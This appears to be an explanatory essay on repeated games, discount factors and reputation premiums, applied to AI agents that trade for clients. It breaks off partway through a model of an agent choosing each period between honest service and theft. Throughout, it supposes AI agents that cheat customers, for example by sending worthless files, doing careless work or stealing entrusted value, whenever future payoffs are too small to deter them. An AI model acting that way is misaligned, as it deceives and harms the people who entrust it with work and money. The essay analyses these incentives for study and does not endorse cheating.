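# Repeated payoffs, discount factors and good behaviour in AI agents

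## What does it mean for future payoffs to give an agent a reason to behave well?

In game theory, a repeated game is one in which the same parties face the same choice many times, and each can see what the others did before. In *Lectures 5—6*, a set of MIT course slides, Wolitzky (2024) calls repeated games economists' basic model of long-run relationships. The parties' memory links the rounds, even if nothing material carries over from one to the next. Someone who loses money to a cheat on Monday can refuse to deal with the cheat on Tuesday, and a would-be cheat who foresees this has a reason to stay honest on Monday.

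Economists developed the theory for people, firms and states, but it also applies to AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal with little supervision. Such agents can sell services, hire other agents for part of a job or hold a client's money. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) study an AI agent in a market where customers rely on its reputation, meaning what they know of its past conduct. In each period of their model, the agent either serves its customers honestly or steals part of the value they have entrusted to it. They ask whether fear of losing its reputation is enough to make the agent behave well, which here means acting honestly or cooperatively, whatever the motive.

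How much reason future payoffs give an agent to behave well depends largely on its discount factor, written δ. This is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the agent gives to a payoff one period later relative to the same payoff now. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next period is worth 9 today.

### One round of the prisoner's dilemma

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked at the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute, around 1950. The name comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get heavier sentences if both confess than if both stay silent.

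Trade has the same structure. Suppose two agents agree to swap datasets, and each can send either the real file (cooperate) or a worthless one (defect). Slantchev's lecture notes, *Game Theory* (2004), use the following payoffs, with the first agent's payoff first in each cell.

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

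By defecting, the first agent gets 3 instead of 2 if the second agent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the second agent defects. Defecting gives it 1 more in both cases, so it does not need to guess what the second agent will do. The second agent can reason the same way, and the two end up with 1 each when they could have had 2 each.

Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game, meaning the only combination of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either agent could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. That difference of 1 is the one-time gain from cheating, the extra payoff an agent gets in a single period by cheating instead of behaving honestly.

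The argument applies to unselfish agents as well as greedy ones. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the payoffs can stand for any goals, and players who pursue those goals rationally can still all end up worse off. For example, two agents devoted to different charities could reach the same bad outcome as two swindlers.

### The same game, many times

Now let the two agents play again and again. The single interaction that they repeat is the stage game. An agent's lifetime payoff is the sum of its payoffs in all periods, each weighted by how far off it is. If u₀ is today's payoff, u₁ the next period's, and so on, the total is

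u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …

or, for short, the sum of δ^t times the payoff in period t. The weight falls by the same proportion each period. At δ = 0.9 a payoff counts for 0.9 of its face value after one period, 0.81 after two and about 0.35 after ten.

If z is the present value of a payoff of 1 in every period, then z = 1 + δ + δ² + …, where δ is the discount factor. Multiplying by δ gives δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which is the same series without its first term, so δz = z − 1 and z = 1/(1 − δ). The stream is worth 10 when δ = 0.90, 20 when δ = 0.95, and 100 when δ = 0.99. Small differences in δ can therefore make a large difference to the value of the stream, which doubles whenever the gap between δ and 1 halves.

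Of the 10 that the stream is worth at δ = 0.90, today's payoff makes up 1 and everything later makes up 9. The discounted sum of what an agent expects to earn from the next period on is its continuation value, and this is what cheating can put at risk. (Many papers multiply the whole sum by 1 − δ, which turns it into an average per period. The ranking of strategies stays the same.)

Whether cheating puts future payoffs at risk depends on how the other side reacts. The harshest reaction is grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until the other side cheats once and never cooperating again. Against a partner who plays it, with δ = 0.9, an agent that cooperates forever gets 2 × 10 = 20. An agent that cheats today gets 3 now and 1 in every later period, which is worth 3 + 9 = 12, so cooperating is better. At δ = 0.2, cooperating is worth 2.5 and cheating 3.25, so cheating is better. The critical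 discount factor is the lowest δ at which cooperation is in both agents' interest, and Slantchev works it out as 1/2 for this table. A myopic agent, one with δ = 0, compares only today's payoffs of 3 and 2, so it cheats.

A threat of this kind deters only if the agent making it would carry it out. Nash equilibrium doesn't guarantee that, because it requires only that no player gain by departing from the course the game actually takes. Game theorists therefore usually require a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing at any point the game could reach, including points it never reaches if everyone follows those strategies.

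Grim trigger shows the difference. Suppose both agents follow the rule as stated above, and the second agent cheats anyway in the first round. The first agent will now defect forever. But the first agent has not yet cheated, so the rule still requires the second agent to cooperate in round two, for a payoff of 0. The second agent would do better to defect immediately and get 1. Slantchev calls this version naive for that reason. He fixes it by making an agent's own cheating trigger its defection as well. After any cheating, both agents then defect forever, and neither can gain by returning to cooperation on its own.

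Cooperation is not guaranteed, however high the agents' δ, because it is also an equilibrium for both to defect in every round, each expecting the other to do the same. Future payoffs give an agent a reason to behave well only if its partners would treat it differently after it cheats.

It also matters whether the agents know when the game will stop. If both know which round is the last, both defect in it because they have no future payoffs to lose. Nothing they do in the round before can then affect the last one, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. In the prisoner's dilemma, it means that defecting in every round is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium for any fixed number of rounds, however large.

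People do not play that way. *The Social Contract, the Game of Life and the Shadow* (Skyrms, 2022) describes a 1950 experiment in which Flood and Dresher had two people play a version of the dilemma a hundred times. Both players cooperated in 60 rounds, and they played the one-round Nash equilibrium in only 14. Flood took this as evidence against the theory. John Nash replied that the hundred rounds were one large game, too long for anyone to reason backwards through. He thought the players were behaving roughly as they should in a game with "an indeterminate stop point" or in an infinite game with "interest on utility".

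### What goes into the discount factor

Nash's two phrases correspond to two quite different reasons for giving later payoffs less weight.

Interest on utility is time preference, meaning that the agent, or whoever it earns for, would rather have a payoff sooner. Economists usually state this as a discount rate r, which gives a discount factor δ = 1/(1 + r). A rate of 10% per period gives a factor of about 0.91. A high rate means a low factor, which is easy to mix up when reading across papers.

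A discount factor can also represent uncertainty about when the game will end. Suppose an agent is perfectly patient, but after each round there is only a 90% chance of another, called the continuation probability. The agent has a 0.81 probability of reaching the second round from now, so a payoff of 1 in that round is worth 0.81 on average. It would be worth the same to an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 in a game that was certain to continue. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Infinitely Repeated Games*, teach impatience and the risk of an ending as two equivalent interpretations of the discount factor. The equivalence assumes that the agent is risk-neutral, meaning that it values a 50% chance of a payoff of 2 as much as a certain payoff of 1.

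Both reasons can be at work together. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, combines them in two steps. Because of time preference, a guaranteed payment of 1 next period is worth 1/(1 + r) now. If the payment arrives only when the game goes on, its worth shrinks again by the chance that it does. So

δ = (1 − chance of ending) / (1 + r).

A game that may stop at any time differs from one with a fixed end, even if the two last equally long on average. Rasmusen compares a game of exactly eight periods with one that lasts eight periods in expectation. After seven periods, the first has one round left, and backward induction applies. The second, if it is still running, is expected to last eight more, because the chance of ending is the same in every period. Rasmusen warns that if this chance climbs towards certainty, as a mortality rate does, the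 usual results on cooperation no longer hold, even if no round is ever sure to be the last. An agent with a known retirement date, or one that everybody expects to be obsolete by spring, is closer to that case than to one with a constant chance of ending.

The discount factor δ also depends on the length of a period, which is the time between interactions. People state interest rates per year, but δ applies from one interaction to the next. At 10% a year, an agent that deals with its partner once a year has a factor of 0.909. If they deal daily, the factor is 1.1 to the power −1/365, or about 0.9997. The table compares this with the effect of a 1% chance that the agent is replaced after each interaction.

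| Time between interactions | δ from a 10% yearly rate alone | Worth of a steady 1 per interaction | δ with a 1% chance of replacement added | Worth of a steady 1 per interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.909 | 11 | 0.900 | 10 |
| One week | 0.9982 | 548 | 0.9882 | 85 |
| One day | 0.9997 | 3,830 | 0.9897 | 97 |

The risk of replacement hardly matters in the yearly relationship, but in the daily one it is nearly all that matters, cutting the value of future payoffs from 3,830 to 97. Greater patience can't make up for this, because a 1% chance of replacement per interaction caps δ at 0.99 even for an agent that doesn't mind waiting at all. Replacement risk matters even more for software that trades many times a day.

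Much then depends on whether the risk attaches to interactions or to the calendar. If the 1% chance is per day and the agent completes a hundred deals a day, its chance of surviving from one deal to the next is about 0.9999, and the future is worth roughly a hundred times as much as under a 1% risk per deal. Anyone who quotes a discount factor for an agent without saying how often it acts has left out half the information. (Whose patience and whose survival should go into the sum, the model's or its owner's, is a separate problem.)

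*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) shows that faster dealings are sure to favour honesty only when the partners can see exactly what each other did. Shortening the period then has the same effect as lowering the interest rate. When the partners see only imperfect signs of each other's conduct, a lower interest rate still always widens the scope for cooperation, but shorter periods narrow it once the interest rate is small. Very short periods leave little time for evidence of cheating to build up before the next move. This is a problem for fast software markets, where a customer may not find out for weeks whether the work was any good.

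The parties often do not know δ precisely, especially when it reflects how long the relationship will last. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) gives this uncertainty as one reason to look for equilibria that do not depend on the exact value. An AI agent's owner may upgrade or withdraw it at short notice, so a confident claim about the exact value of δ deserves some suspicion.

### Good conduct that pays and good conduct for its own sake

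The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Hume on two neighbouring farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would gain if each helped with the other's harvest. But neither cares about the other, and the first to receive help would have no reason to return it, so each works alone and both lose their harvests.

The two farmers would have saved their corn if they had been kind to each other. They might also have saved it if they had expected to farm side by side for many more harvests, with help next year depending on help this year. Kindness is a motive for good conduct, and the prospect of future help is an incentive for it. An observer who saw the farmers working together might not be able to tell which one had led them to do it.

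Suppose an agent dislikes cheating in itself, as much as it dislikes losing 2 units in the payoff table. Its payoff from defecting drops from 3 to 1 if the other side cooperates, and from 1 to −1 if the other side defects. Cooperation now brings more in both cases (2 against 1, and 0 against −1), so the agent cooperates even in a single round with a stranger. Its decision doesn't depend on future payoffs or δ. Any dislike worth more than 1 unit would have the same effect.

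An agent that cooperates only for the future payoffs will look the same as one that dislikes cheating through the middle of a long relationship. The first agent may cheat when it has less future payoff to lose, or none, as in a known last round, with a customer who will never return, or when the chance of replacement jumps from 1% to 60%. The agent that dislikes cheating will still cooperate in these cases.

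Gatta and colleagues assume an agent that looks ahead and maximises its own income, and they work out when it has a financial incentive to serve honestly. To apply this analysis, an outsider needs estimates of the agent's fees, its prospects of repeat business, the amount it could steal and the chance that it will still be operating next month. All of these are easier to check than whether an AI system values honesty. But the result applies only under the conditions assumed, and a change in any of them can reverse it even if the agent stays the same.

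## How much must the future count for cooperation to hold?

How much the future must count depends on the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. An agent gets T (temptation) if it defects while its partner cooperates, R (reward) if both cooperate, P (punishment) if both defect, and S (the sucker's payoff) if it cooperates while its partner defects. In the dataset swap, T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. Any game of this form with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma.

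### The grim-trigger condition

Suppose the partner plays grim trigger, in the version where cheating by either side sets off permanent defection. An agent that always cooperates gets R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − δ). An agent that cheats today gets T now and P in every later period, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP. Moving the terms with δ to one side gives δ(T − P) ≥ T − R, so

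δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For the dataset swap, the threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2. An agent that plans to cheat next month will face the same comparison then, so the condition also rules out later cheating. If the two agents have different payoffs or discount factors, each must meet its own condition.

The inequality is easier to use in another form:

T − R ≤ (R − P) × δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation holds when the one-time gain from defecting is no larger than the loss per period once cooperation ends, multiplied by the present value of receiving 1 in every period from the next one on. That present value is 9 at a discount factor of δ = 0.9 and 99 at δ = 0.99. An agent with δ = 0.9 will therefore turn down a one-time gain of up to nine times what it would lose in each later period.

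Cooperation requires a very high discount factor when the temptation to cheat is large. If an agent gains 100 today by cheating and loses 1 in each later period, the critical discount factor is 100/101, or about 0.9901. An agent with a 1% chance of replacement after each interaction can't have a δ above 0.99, so it would cheat however patient it was.

### Cheating that the partner misses or finds late

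So far the partner has noticed every cheat at once. Suppose instead that it can check only some of the files, and that it detects a cheat with probability p. If it misses the cheat, cooperation goes on as before. The agent still gains T − R today, but it loses the future benefits of cooperation only with probability p. The right-hand side of the inequality shrinks to p(R − P) × δ/(1 − δ), and rearranging gives

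δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − R + p(R − P)).

For the dataset swap, the discount factor must be at least 1/(1 + p). If an agent can't gain by cheating once, it also can't gain by cheating repeatedly until its partner notices, because it faces the same trade-off each time.

Detection may also be certain but slow. If the partner takes L periods to react, the agent can collect T for L periods before it drops to P. This is worth less than steady cooperation only if

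δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Cooperation in the dataset swap requires δ^L to be at least 1/2. An agent that trades daily and discounts at 10% a year meets this condition even if its partner takes about seven years to react. If the agent also has a 1% chance of being replaced each day, its partner must react within about 67 days, so a customer who audits the work once a quarter could not deter it.

The critical discount factor also depends on how long the punishment lasts. It is lowest under grim trigger, the harshest threat available here, because the punishment never ends. If the agents instead defect for n periods and then go back to cooperating, the cheat loses (R − P)(δ + δ² + … + δ^n). With one period of punishment, the loss in the dataset swap is δ, which is always less than the gain of 1 from cheating. Two or three periods are enough to bring the critical discount factor close to that of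 grim trigger.

| Arrangement in the dataset swap | Critical δ |
|---|---|
| Certain, immediate detection; defection forever | 0.50 |
| The same, with three periods of defection | 0.54 |
| The same, with two periods of defection | 0.62 |
| Detection with probability 0.5; defection forever | 0.67 |
| Detection with probability 0.1; defection forever | 0.91 |
| Reaction after 5 periods of cheating; defection forever | 0.87 |
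| Reaction after 10 periods of cheating; defection forever | 0.93 |

If cheating is detected with probability 0.1 each period, an agent that keeps cheating goes unnoticed for ten periods on average. The critical discount factor δ is still a little lower than with a fixed delay of ten periods, because random checks catch some cheating early, and the extra deterrence from those cases outweighs the loss when cheating lasts longer than ten.

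False alarms do more damage than missed cheating. Suppose a noisy connection sometimes corrupts an honest file. In each period an alarm goes off with probability q if both agents were honest and with probability p if one of them cheated, and any alarm ends cooperation for good. In the dataset swap, the critical discount factor becomes 1/(1 + p − 2q). With p = 0.5 and q = 0.1 it is 0.77, up from 0.67 without false alarms. If q is at least half of p, no δ below 1 can sustain cooperation. Honest agents can then expect only about 1/q periods before a false alarm ends their cooperation, so the future gains from honesty are too small to deter cheating.

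### A known last round

When both agents know which round is the last, backward induction rules out cooperation at any δ. In a contract for exactly twelve monthly jobs, for example, the partner will defect in the last job whatever happens in the earlier ones, so lower interest rates or a more patient agent would make no difference.

The argument works only if the last round has a single equilibrium. Suppose that after their final swap the two agents decide whether to recommend each other to customers, and that each gets 3 if both do so and nothing otherwise. This decision has two equilibria, one where both recommend and one where neither does. The agents can then agree to recommend each other only if every swap was honest. Cheating in the final swap gains an agent 1 but loses it 3, so neither agent has reason to cheat then or in the earlier swaps.

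The argument also holds only if each agent is sure what the other wants. Suppose there is no discounting and a 1% chance that the partner always plays grim trigger. If all ordinary agents defected in every round, an agent would lose 1 by cooperating in the first round with an ordinary partner, which it has a 99% chance of facing. Against a grim-trigger partner, it could cooperate until the last round and defect there, earning N − 1 more over N rounds than by defecting from the start. With more than 100 rounds, the expected gain exceeds the expected loss, so defection in every round is no longer an equilibrium.

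Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved more generally that if a finite game is long enough, a small doubt about the players' payoffs can support nearly any outcome that gives each player more than it could secure alone. Research on reputation examines how an agent can exploit such doubts when its partners keep changing.

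### What the folk theorem permits

Folk theorems are a family of results that game theorists knew in the 1950s before anyone had published one. In an infinitely repeated game, if the players are patient enough, any average payoffs that are feasible and individually rational can arise in equilibrium. Payoffs are feasible if some mix of the stage game's outcomes produces them. They are individually rational if each player gets more than its minmax payoff, the lowest amount the others can hold it to when it makes its best reply. In the dataset swap, the minmax payoff is 1, because the worst a partner can do is defect and the best reply to that is also to defect.

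James Friedman's 1971 version of the folk theorem relies on the threat of returning forever to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. It covers all feasible payoffs that are better for every player than that equilibrium, and the equilibria it constructs are subgame-perfect. Fudenberg and Maskin extended the result to all feasible payoffs above the minmax level. With three or more players, their theorem needs an extra condition, roughly that the group can reward or punish one member without doing the same to all the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two versions cover the same payoffs because mutual defection is both the Nash equilibrium and the minmax outcome.

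These results assume that everyone sees what everyone did. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) extends them to players who see only noisy public evidence. Its main condition is that the evidence must make it possible to tell one player's cheating from another's, at least statistically. When agents exchange files, a bad file can be traced to its sender. But if two agents build something together and can observe only whether it worked, a failure may look the same whichever of them cut corners. If they can only punish both, each false alarm lowers both their payoffs, as in the calculation above.

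None of these theorems predicts cooperation, because always defecting remains an equilibrium at every δ. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) use this point in *Algorithmic Cooperation* to explain why it takes experiments to find out how people play the repeated game. Some equilibria are also unequal. If the first agent sends a worthless file in two swaps out of five and the second is always honest, the first averages 2.4 and the second 1.2. If both are patient enough, the second will accept this, because refusing would leave it with 1. Cooperation between the players may also harm outsiders, as when sellers keep their prices high together.

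Fudenberg and Maskin themselves later called the theory "somewhat disappointing" because its predictions are not sharp (quoted in Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*). The critical discount factor is a minimum requirement for good behaviour. A self-interested agent will cheat if its discount factor is below that level, but a higher one doesn't guarantee cooperation, which also depends on what the agent expects of its partner.

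### When the partner might defect anyway

The grim-trigger condition assumes that the partner starts by cooperating. An agent that isn't sure of this also has to consider the risk of cooperating alone and receiving S, a payoff that does not appear in the condition.

Economists have addressed this with risk dominance, an idea John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced in 1988. A choice is risk-dominant if it is best for a player who thinks the other player is equally likely to make either choice. To keep the problem manageable, economists usually compare only two strategies, grim trigger and always defecting. The values below are multiplied by 1 − δ to give averages per period.

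| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays grim trigger** | R | (1 − δ)S + δP |
| **Agent always defects** | (1 − δ)T + δP | P |

With each kind of partner equally likely, grim trigger is at least as good if the entries in its row add up to at least as much as those in the row below. The two δP terms cancel, which leaves R − P ≥ (1 − δ)(T − S), or

δ ≥ 1 − (R − P)/(T − S).

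For the dataset swap, this threshold is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, compared with 1/2 for the grim-trigger condition. If a lone cooperator lost 5 instead of getting nothing, this threshold would rise to 7/8, while the grim-trigger threshold would stay at 1/2.

An even chance of meeting a cooperative partner is an arbitrary cutoff. The same comparison gives the lowest probability at which cooperating is worthwhile, which is (1 − δ)/δ in the dataset swap. At δ = 0.55, just above the grim-trigger threshold, an agent must be 82% sure that its partner will cooperate. This falls to 50% at δ = 2/3 and 11% at δ = 0.9. A higher discount factor therefore helps even when cooperation is already an equilibrium, because it raises the future benefits of finding a good partner, while the loss from meeting a bad one is still limited to a single round.

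### What people do in the laboratory

Experimenters can't have students play a game forever, so after each round the game continues with a known probability, which serves as the discount factor δ.

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó had 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, play prisoner's dilemmas for money. In half of the sessions, someone rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game went on, with a continuation probability of 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, the students knew they would play exactly one, two or four rounds, which are the average lengths for those three probabilities. No two students met in more than one game.

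People cooperated 9% of the time in one-round games, 27% when the continuation probability was 1/2 and 37% when it was 3/4. These figures leave out the first three games under each condition, when people were still learning. People also cooperated more when the ending was random than when the length was fixed. In the first round, 46% cooperated when the game would last four rounds on average, against 35% when it would last exactly four. In the fourth round, 35% cooperated in the random-ending games and 11% in the fixed-length games, which was close to the rate in one-round games. Backward induction predicts no cooperation in any round of the fixed-length game. People did not follow it fully, but they largely stopped cooperating in the last round.

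Dal Bó also used two slightly different payoff tables. The grim-trigger threshold is 0.54 for the first and 0.45 for the second, so at a continuation probability of 1/2, mutual cooperation was an equilibrium only with the second. Both players cooperated in 3% of rounds with the first table and 19% with the second. Risk dominance can't account for this difference, since its threshold is 2/3 for both tables. But 19% is still low, and with the second table a player needed to be about 88% sure the other would cooperate before cooperating was the better bet.

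Early experiments found much weaker effects of repetition, partly because each person played only one repeated game under each set of conditions. Dal Bó and Fréchette had 266 students at New York University play between 23 and 77 repeated games each, with a new, randomly assigned partner every time. A lone defector got 50 points, a lone cooperator 12, and each player got 25 if both defected. The payoff for mutual cooperation, R, was 32, 40 or 48. The table shows the share of students who cooperated in the first round, over all games.

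| | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim-trigger threshold | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Risk-dominance threshold | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Cooperation at δ = 1/2 | 10% | 19% | 39% |
| Cooperation at δ = 3/4 | 26% | 61% | 85% |

As students gained experience, cooperation fell where it was not an equilibrium, from 29% in the earliest games to under 6% after more than a hundred rounds of play. It also fell where it was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, from 31% to 22%. It rose only where it was risk-dominant, from 47% to 71%. Even there, three of the nine sessions had less cooperation in the last game than in the first. Students cooperated more where they needed less confidence in their partner. In the three risk-dominant treatments, the cooperation rate was 39% where the required confidence was 38%, 61% where it was 27%, and 85% where it was 16%.

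One experiment with three values of R is limited evidence. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016; journal version 2018) is a survey that pools data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. More than two thirds of the participants came from papers by Dal Bó, Fréchette or both, but they report that the main results hold without that data. By the seventh repeated game, first-round cooperation was 49% where cooperation was an equilibrium and 14% where it was not. When the same data are sorted by risk dominance, the rates are 56% where cooperation was risk dominant and 16% where it was not.

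The gap between those two pairs of figures is modest, and the cases where δ falls between the two thresholds give a better reason to prefer risk dominance. In those cases, Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey finds cooperation at about the level of one-round games. In one of them, δ was 0.75 and the grim-trigger threshold was only 0.5, but a lone cooperator lost eight times as much as mutual cooperation would have gained. By the seventh game, nobody cooperated in the first round. The grim-trigger threshold can't explain this because it leaves out S. Risk dominance doesn't guarantee cooperation either, since rates were high only where δ was well above the risk-dominance threshold.

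Some of the pooled experiments used payoffs in the same proportions as the dataset swap, with thresholds of 1/2 and 2/3. In the seventh game, about 40% of participants started by cooperating at δ = 0.75, and about 70% at δ = 0.9. Assuming that cooperation sets in at δ = 1/2 therefore greatly overestimates how many would cooperate at δ = 0.75.

The survey also covers evidence on why people cooperated. Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens let players choose one action in case the current round was the last and another in case it was not. Players cooperated more when the game would continue, and few cooperated in a last round even when they knew the other player was cooperating. Anna Dreber and colleagues found that people who gave more money to strangers were more likely to cooperate only in repeated games where cooperation was not an equilibrium. Most of the cooperation looks like investment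 in future payoffs, so these experiments are a fair test of the theory for self-interested players.

The experiments are a less direct test of patience, because nearly all of them vary the chance that the game continues. None of those in the pooled data combines a random ending with shrinking payoffs. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) compared several ways of producing the same δ, including guaranteed rounds with shrinking payoffs. At the same δ, people defected more and fewer used grim trigger when they could expect longer interactions, even though the games are equivalent for a risk-neutral player who maximises income.

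People also changed how they punished when they were unsure what their partner had chosen. With clear information, most players in the survey's data always defected, used grim trigger or used tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move. Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Dreber ran games in which the computer reversed each choice with a probability of 1/8 in most treatments, and the players saw only the result. Many players still cooperated in the first round, but they waited for two or three bad results before they retaliated, or went back to cooperating after a spell of punishment. Such strategies, including tit-for-tat, fitted 74% of the data with noise and 47% without it. Grim trigger's share fell from 12% without noise to 5% with it, although in theory it could still have supported cooperation.

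## When is a reputation worth more than the gain from cheating?

In the dataset swap, the agent that is cheated is also the one that punishes the cheater. Most sellers have many customers, and a customer who buys only once can't punish a seller by withdrawing future business. The seller may still have a reason to treat that customer well if other customers would find out about the cheating and go elsewhere.

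Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm's reputation is worth more than the gain from cheating in a market where nobody can go to court. Customers in their model can't tell good work from bad before they pay, but they share information at no cost. One period after a firm cheats anybody, every customer knows, and none of them will buy from it again without inspecting the product first. The firm can't return under a new name, and its managers care only about wealth.

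The threat of losing future sales may not keep a firm honest. In a perfectly competitive market, the price of good work falls to what it costs to produce, so the firm makes no profit on future sales and loses nothing if they stop. It earns more by delivering bad work once at the price of good work and then closing. Customers foresee this and pay only for the lowest quality, which they can check for themselves. Good work then disappears from the market, even if customers would have paid its full cost.

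To stay honest, the firm must earn something above cost in every period. This extra income is the premium.

### The size of the premium

Shapiro derived a formula for the premium in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), the working-paper version of *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983). For example, an AI agent might translate one contract per period. A careful translation costs it 10 in computing and checking, and a careless one costs 4. The customer finds out which it was only after paying, so the agent gains 6 once by being careless.

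If the price is p, an honest agent earns p − 10 in every period. At a discount rate of r per period, that income is worth (p − 10)(1 + r)/r, counting today's. An agent that cheats once and leaves the market gets p − 4. Honesty is at least as good if

(p − 10)(1 + r)/r ≥ p − 4,

which simplifies to p − 10 ≥ 6r. In general,

premium ≥ r × one-time gain.

An agent that cheats gains an extra 6 today, which it could invest at rate r to earn 6r per period. To deter cheating, the premium must be at least 6r per period. This is the grim-trigger condition in different symbols, because 1/r equals δ/(1 − δ) and a seller that leaves the market earns nothing afterwards.

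The premium is small for a patient agent. At δ = 0.99, r is about 1% and the careful translation must sell for about 10.06. The required price rises to 10.67 at δ = 0.9 and to 16 at δ = 0.5.

A customer who knows these costs can use the price to judge whether a seller is likely to cheat. If r is 10%, a seller that charges 10.20 for a careful translation would earn more by cheating, so the customer should expect a careless one whatever the seller promises. Klein and Leffler describe the premium as "protection money" that customers pay for performance. They credit the idea to Adam Smith, who observed that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than other workmen of equal skill because of the precious metals in their care.

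Shapiro's basic model fixes sales at one unit per period. In Klein and Leffler's model, a cheating firm can take on more orders, and it will want to because bad work is cheaper to produce. A high enough price can still keep the firm honest, as long as cheating would increase its output by at most 1/r times its honest output, where r is the interest rate per period. At 5%, that limit is twenty times. Klein and Leffler expect most firms to stay well below it, because production costs usually climb steeply as a firm expands.

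Software is a harder case. An agent that takes payment in advance and delivers junk could accept thousands of orders at almost no cost, limited only by the number of willing customers. For the agent that trades daily and discounts at 10% a year, cheating becomes more profitable than keeping its reputation once it can sell more than about 3,800 times its normal output. A 1% daily chance of replacement lowers that threshold to about 96 times.

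### Where the premium goes

New sellers attracted by the steady profit can't drive the price down as they normally would, because customers take a lower price as a sign of bad work. In Shapiro's model, a new seller has to prove itself by selling its first careful translation for 4, the price of a careless one, and so loses 6. After that it earns a premium of 6r per period, which is exactly the normal return on an investment of 6, so over its whole life it makes no more than it could have made elsewhere.

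The same sum gives the value of a good reputation. A premium of 6r per period, starting next period, is worth 6 today, exactly the one-time gain from cheating. Shapiro notes that this leaves sellers indifferent between honesty and cheating, and that any small cost of changing quality would make them prefer honesty. But free entry leaves no margin for error, so if customers base the premium on δ = 0.99 and the agent's true δ is 0.97, the agent will cheat.

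Klein and Leffler's firms instead use up the profit by competing to spend on things that are worthless if customers leave, such as a logo, an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop. This spending works like collateral, since a firm that cheats can't get it back. Customers who don't know the firm's costs can't work out whether the price includes a large enough premium, but they can see that the firm has spent money it will recover only by staying in business. On this account, advertising can reassure customers even if it contains no information about the product.

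### What makes the premium larger or smaller

The r in Shapiro's formula rises with the interest rate and with the time between purchases. Slow or unreliable detection has the same effect as a higher r. If customers discover bad work only after n periods, the required premium is (1 + r)^n − 1 times the one-time gain. If they discover it with probability p each time, the premium is r/p times the gain. The table applies these formulas to the translation agent, with r at 1% per job.

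| When customers discover careless work | Premium needed on a job that costs 10 |
|---|---|
| Always, after one job | 0.06 |
| One time in ten | 0.60 |
| Always, after 30 jobs | 2.09 |
| Always, after 100 jobs | 10.23 |

If faults take 100 jobs to surface, the premium is larger than the cost of the work. Such a market may have no honest sellers, because customers would rather buy the careless version for 4 than the careful one for over 20.

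Growth lowers the premium needed to deter cheating. Klein and Leffler point out that a firm with growing demand has more future income at stake relative to what it can gain by cheating today. If r is 10% and the number of jobs grows by 5% per period, the translation agent needs a premium of only 0.29 per job, compared with 0.60 without growth. In a shrinking market it would need more than 0.60.

A minimum quality standard also lowers the premium, because it reduces what an agent can save by cheating. If a marketplace tested every agent and could reliably exclude any that spent less than 7 on a translation, the one-time gain would fall from 6 to 3 and the premium would halve. Customers who want careful work gain, but those who would have been happy with the version that costs 4 can no longer buy it. Shapiro finds that the best standard is always strict enough to remove products that some customers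 would have preferred.

### A seller whose business grows with its reputation

The translation agent sells one job per period, however good its record is. In practice, a seller with a better record gets more customers and larger jobs, so it has more future income to lose but also holds more of other people's money. Gatta and colleagues built their model of AI agents around this tension.

In one model, an agent's reputation consists of two numbers between 0 and 1. The score F measures how well customers rate the agent on average. The depth of record M measures how much evidence supports that score, with recent evidence counting for more. These numbers determine v(F, M), the volume of business that customers entrust to the agent in a period. Volume rises with both numbers and is zero if either is zero. The same increase in score adds more business when the record is deeper.

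In their numerical work, Gatta and colleagues set the volume v, which can be at most 1, to the square root of F × M. An agent with a score of 0.9 then handles a volume of 0.3 if its depth is 0.1, and 0.9 if its depth is 0.9.

In each period, the agent chooses between two courses:

- **Honesty.** The agent earns a fee f on each unit of volume. It also decides how much effort to put into the work. Effort costs money now and improves the score later.
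- **Theft.** The agent takes a share θ of the volume and pays a cost κ to re-enter the market. It starts the next period with a poor score and a thin record.

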